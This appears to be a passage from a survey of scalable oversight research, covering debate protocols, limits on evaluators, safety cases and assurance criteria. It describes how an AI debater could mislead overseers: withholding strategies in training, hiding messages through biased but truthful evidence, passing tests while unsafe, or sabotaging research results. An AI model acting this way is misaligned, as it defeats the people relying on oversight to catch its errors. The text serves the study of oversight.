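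False objections are harder to count when nobody has a complete list of the real ones. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) had models look for unstated limitations in scientific papers. The researchers examined 100 objections that matched nothing on the reference list. They classed 13% as plainly wrong, 40% as correct but more specific than the list, and 27% as plausible concerns that the list had left out. Counting every unlisted objection as false would have greatly overstated how often the models were wrong. The researchers did the classifying themselves, so they may have been generous.

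Errors that arise naturally may be harder to catch than planted ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems and revises them until a critic accepts them. Human referees then assessed the results. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier revisions accepted incomplete versions seven times, while a critic that had not seen the earlier revisions rejected them all. Repeated challenge may therefore make a critic more lenient, so that it stops objecting while the proof still has flaws.

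On another problem, a critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct but in need of minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic accepted a wrong solution that relied on a technical claim its references didn't prove. When the researchers later showed this solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions.

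## Can a stopping rule certify the overseer's judgement?

To certify a verdict, a rule has to give an error bound that holds even if the system under review can't be trusted. The best evidence that this is possible is that some protocols already have such bounds. When a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, a schedule with a conflict gets through at most 5% of the time, however clever and dishonest the defender is. Li and colleagues proved a similar limit for debates about stable arguments, and it holds for each question separately. Neither proof depends on the defender's motives, training or past record.

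The best argument against certification comes from the assumptions in the same proofs. The 5% figure assumes that the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 99% of the time. Suppose the organiser always misreads sessions listed in another time zone, and the schedule's only conflict involves one of them. If the organiser makes no other mistakes, every check passes, the evidence reaches its threshold after 60 checks, and the organiser is certain to accept the bad schedule. The record of this review looks just like the record for a good schedule. Similarly, the limit proved by Li and colleagues holds only if the challenger is honest and capable, which the debate doesn't test.

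A second evaluator could test the organiser by planting conflicts. But that evaluator might also misread time zones and never think to plant a conflict that depends on them, so someone would have to test the second evaluator too.

### Distinctions the overseer cannot see

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) formalises this regress of evaluators by describing each evaluator in terms of the inputs it can't tell apart. In one example, a judge marks twenty worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, but the judge reads only the final answer. The solutions therefore form ten pairs with matching answers, and the judge has to give both solutions in a pair the same mark. A longer marking scheme doesn't help if it still covers only final answers.

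The judge can't discover this gap by looking at the solutions one at a time, because a valid solution and its flawed partner look identical to the judge. Discovering it requires another evaluator who can tell the two apart, and that evaluator may have gaps too. Mahran concludes that the regress "has no privileged end point".

A system that sees more than its evaluator can also hide this. A system that reads the reasoning can give exactly the same answers as one that doesn't. A safety argument or stopping rule based only on behaviour therefore can't establish that a system lacks an ability, unless it assumes that the system is cooperating.

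Adding an evaluator helps only if it can distinguish things that all the existing ones confuse. A second judge who reads only the reasoning would be enough to separate all twenty solutions, while ten copies of the first judge still couldn't tell apart the two solutions in each pair. Evidence that the defender can't alter helps for the same reason. If the engineer checks the defender's written explanation for contradictions with strain gauge readings from the bridge, and the defender can't influence the gauges, the explanation can mislead the engineer only about things the gauges don't show.

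Mahran notes that the main result doesn't model debate, and a challenger can get around its limit. The limit applies to inputs the evaluator sees separately, and showing two together creates a new input. Two steel certificates might look identical to the engineer until the challenger puts them side by side and points to the grade stamps.

However, the limit also applies to the whole exchange. As in Cho and Sun's result, the engineer can't give different verdicts on a flawed argument and a sound one if the two exchanges look the same.

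### Rice's theorem and a single bridge

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no tower of AI supervisors can certify a general AI system. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property of behaviour, such as never giving an unsafe output, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

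The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this. Given any program, we can write a new one that runs it silently and then, if it stops, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original stops, so a checker that was always right about safety could be used to determine whether the original stops.

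Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to follow everything a general system might do must be just as general itself. No algorithm can then determine whether that supervisor will keep supervising correctly after it modifies itself, and the same is true of its own supervisor. Every finite chain of supervisors therefore has an uncertified system at the top. A weaker supervisor sees only part of the system's behaviour and can miss violations in the rest. According to Gumbau Mezquita, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling can't escape this dilemma.

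But Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, and the engineer only needs a verdict on one argument with 1,000 steps. Someone with enough time could check every step. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle a question about one fixed, finite system.

Rice's theorem also concerns checkers that always answer correctly. An overseer can reject whatever it can't verify. For example, it could accept a program only if Lean has checked a formal proof that the program is safe. If the formal statement of safety is right, this rule never accepts an unsafe program, although it rejects safe programs when nobody can find a proof. The theorem therefore limits the rule's completeness but not its soundness.

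Exhaustive search can take far too long, even for a finite problem. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking a fixed system can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In theory, though, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, if the debaters play perfectly. The judge couldn't do the whole computation alone, which counts against the claim that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises.

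The argument is stronger against unlimited claims, such as "this system will never act unsafely, even after it rewrites itself". Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that developers test on a growing list of inputs as it changes. The system always behaves correctly on the inputs currently on the list and badly on all the others, so it passes every test without ever being safe. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't suggest that such a system is likely to arise by accident. But a company that wanted a guarantee for every bridge an AI system might ever design would have to rule out this kind of system, while an engineer approving one bridge would not.

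### Where a particular chain can end

*Grading the Graders* suggests replacing the general question of who verifies the verifier with the narrower question of what can end a particular chain of checks. Its end points are a decidable checker, a definition or a convention. None of these requires anyone to be competent at raising objections, as Annis's group of suitable objectors does. Another language model doesn't qualify as an end point, because its errors may have the same causes as those of the model it checks.

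An end point certifies only the answer to the question someone chose to check. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, the correct answers were 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. The first checker substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer, but this test could not detect the missing 0. A second checker worked out all the solutions, compared them with the model's answer and found the omission. Both chains ended in exact calculation, but only the second tested whether the answer was complete.

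*Grading the Graders* accepts that its end points can't show that someone asked the right question. In another experiment, a model divided 20 mathematics problems into parts and passed the parts to a checker that had been right on all 42 of its own test cases. The combined system solved 16, 15 and 13 problems in three runs, while the model working alone solved all 20 each time. The results depended mostly on how the model divided the problems, so the checker's accuracy didn't make the combined system reliable.

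For open questions about the world, such as a medical diagnosis, the best available method, according to the paper, is to check answers against independent evidence, which can't guarantee that nothing is missing. The proposal therefore answers Mahran's regress only for questions that someone has already made exact.

### What a protocol inherits from human judgement

Claims about the worst storm or the risk of corrosion depend on human judgement at some point. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving asks what happens when this judgement is consistently wrong.

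The theory of debate starts from an ideal procedure that would give the right answer but is impractical to run, because it may consult people an enormous number of times. Debate is a way to reach the same result with less work. If the people consulted share a mistaken belief, the ideal procedure can go wrong, and a perfect debate then reproduces its error.

Irving proposes assuming that people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions, without assuming which ones. The challenger may choose any set of questions within that share and replace the human answers with its own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win exactly when it has an argument that would hold up despite that share of errors, wherever they occur. This would give a guarantee against any defender without treating the overseer as infallible.

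The drawback is that many true claims would lose. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the challenger may replace 100 answers. If the case for the bridge depends on 60 judgements about wind, the challenger can replace all of them, and the defender loses even if every judgement was correct. A commenter on the UK AISI post raised this problem with an example about whether a particular program halts, where the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

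The choice of questions used to measure ε also matters. People may be right about 99% of the questions that engineers normally meet, but a trained defender could steer every dispute towards the other 1%. People would then be wrong in almost every debate, even though the 99% figure was accurate. Developers can observe which questions debates end on, but they still have to assume how often people get those questions wrong.

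One suggestion in the comments was to estimate ε by giving larger teams of experts more time on the same questions. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method shows how much error a developer can allow for while keeping the protocol useful, but not how often people make mistakes.

The challenger's list of rejected questions may also be too long to write down. Irving would use saved copies, as in cross-examination, and let a copy of the challenger decide whether to reject each question. The overseer would test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out which judgements to reject before the debate begins, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard.

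The protocol could also report doubt when debates lead to questions too different from those on which people are reliable. Irving compares this to Newtonian physics. People who had never heard of relativity could still know at what energies and distances experimenters had tested Newton's laws, and debaters could show them that a question fell outside that range. Similarly, a challenger might show the engineer that the proposed span is longer than any bridge used to test the wind tables, which would give the engineer a specific reason to withhold a verdict.

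### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies debate to a whole system instead of a single claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

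The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well enough that neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. Agents that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small during use, because the company keeps judging the agent's work through debate and retraining it.
4. That many wrong answers can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

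The case develops Barnes's idea that debate justifies answers through training, not through any single exchange. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. The verdict of one debate is weak evidence of whether the system is generally honest, and a system that is almost always honest may still be wrong about the question being debated.

The first claim assumes that the debaters don't hold back during training. A debater might avoid using a strong argument it wants to hide from people, so that training never reinforces that argument. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider it a major gap in their case. One of their ideas is to keep training the challenger while the defender stays fixed. If the defender's score doesn't drop much, this is some evidence that the earlier training hadn't left strong strategies unused. A complete solution might be almost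 as hard as alignment itself, because it would require getting a system to reveal everything it knows that people could verify.

The second claim needs human judges without large systematic errors and a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate and its stability assumption to handle those arguments. They also warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, which prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent.

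The fourth claim rests on the assumption that every remaining error does as much damage as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are wrong, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 wrong actions. An average run then has ten wrong actions, which is too few. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and gets every action wrong in the next also averages 1%, and its one bad run far exceeds 50. The company therefore also needs evidence about whether errors are concentrated in a few runs.

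The fourth claim fails for the bridge, where a single wrong verdict could kill people. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to settings where a few errors do little harm, and say that current techniques can't support a strong case even there. They also leave open how far honest answers lead to good behaviour, since an agent could answer every question correctly and still take harmful actions.

### Indefeasibility

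Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby work on assurance cases, the family of structured arguments that includes safety cases. Their criterion for accepting one is indefeasibility, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. This is stricter than the silence rule because the overseer also needs grounds for thinking that unraised objections wouldn't matter. Indefeasibility resembles stable status in formal argumentation, except that it covers any credible information instead of every argument on a fixed list.

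The debate safety case wouldn't meet this standard yet, because some of the possible defeaters marked in its diagrams remain unanswered. For example, training might settle on a mediocre strategy instead of the one the case depends on. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this, and they also leave the evidence for the stability claim blank. New findings on either point could change a decision to use the agent.

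Indefeasibility can also require checks that an error bound does not. When the organiser makes 60 random checks on a list of 20 requirements, about one requirement on average goes unchecked. The 5% bound already allows for this, so the organiser may accept the schedule. But the unchecked requirement could credibly have failed, and learning that it had would reverse the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion therefore gives the organiser a clear reason to check that requirement before stopping.

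However, the criterion gives no error rate, and someone still has to judge which information is credible. An engineer who has never heard of a certain kind of corrosion won't count it as a credible threat. A capable defender could also persuade the engineer that a real threat isn't credible. Indefeasibility is therefore a useful test of whether the overseer has considered enough, but it can't certify the overseer's judgement of what is credible.

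### Correct verdicts with side effects

Even a perfectly reliable verdict doesn't limit what else the overseer comes to believe from the exchange. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The defender proves that the bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests the cause was neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, so the verdict can be correct even if that suggestion is false.

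A defender can mislead the engineer without saying anything false. Suppose 40 hangers are corroded, 30 on the north side and 10 on the south, and the engineer asks for one example. If the defender picks one at random, it will name a hanger on the north side three times in four, which gives the engineer a fair clue about where the damage is worse. But to blame the contractor responsible for the south side, it can always name one of the ten there. Every answer is correct, so a challenger that checks only whether the named hanger is corroded has no grounds to object.

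In doubly-efficient debate, the defender can hide such a message by slightly shifting its probabilities. For the least sensitive tasks that Holland and colleagues consider, shifts of up to about 1 in 2,400 barely affect its chance of winning. The amount of information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift. With shifts that small, it could take millions of rounds to reveal most of the answer to one yes-or-no question. A defender arguing in ordinary language can choose among many true pieces of evidence, so it may be able to convey far more in far fewer messages.

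The check for persistent biases becomes more sensitive as it covers more rounds. Over 100 rounds, it can detect a bias about ten times smaller than over one. Under the theorem, an unbiased defender of a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins at most once in 150 debates. The overseer has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of sending a hidden message, so it wouldn't stop the defender from naming only hangers on the south side. The error bound applies only to the claim that the two sides debated, so the engineer could correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe and still blame the wrong contractor.
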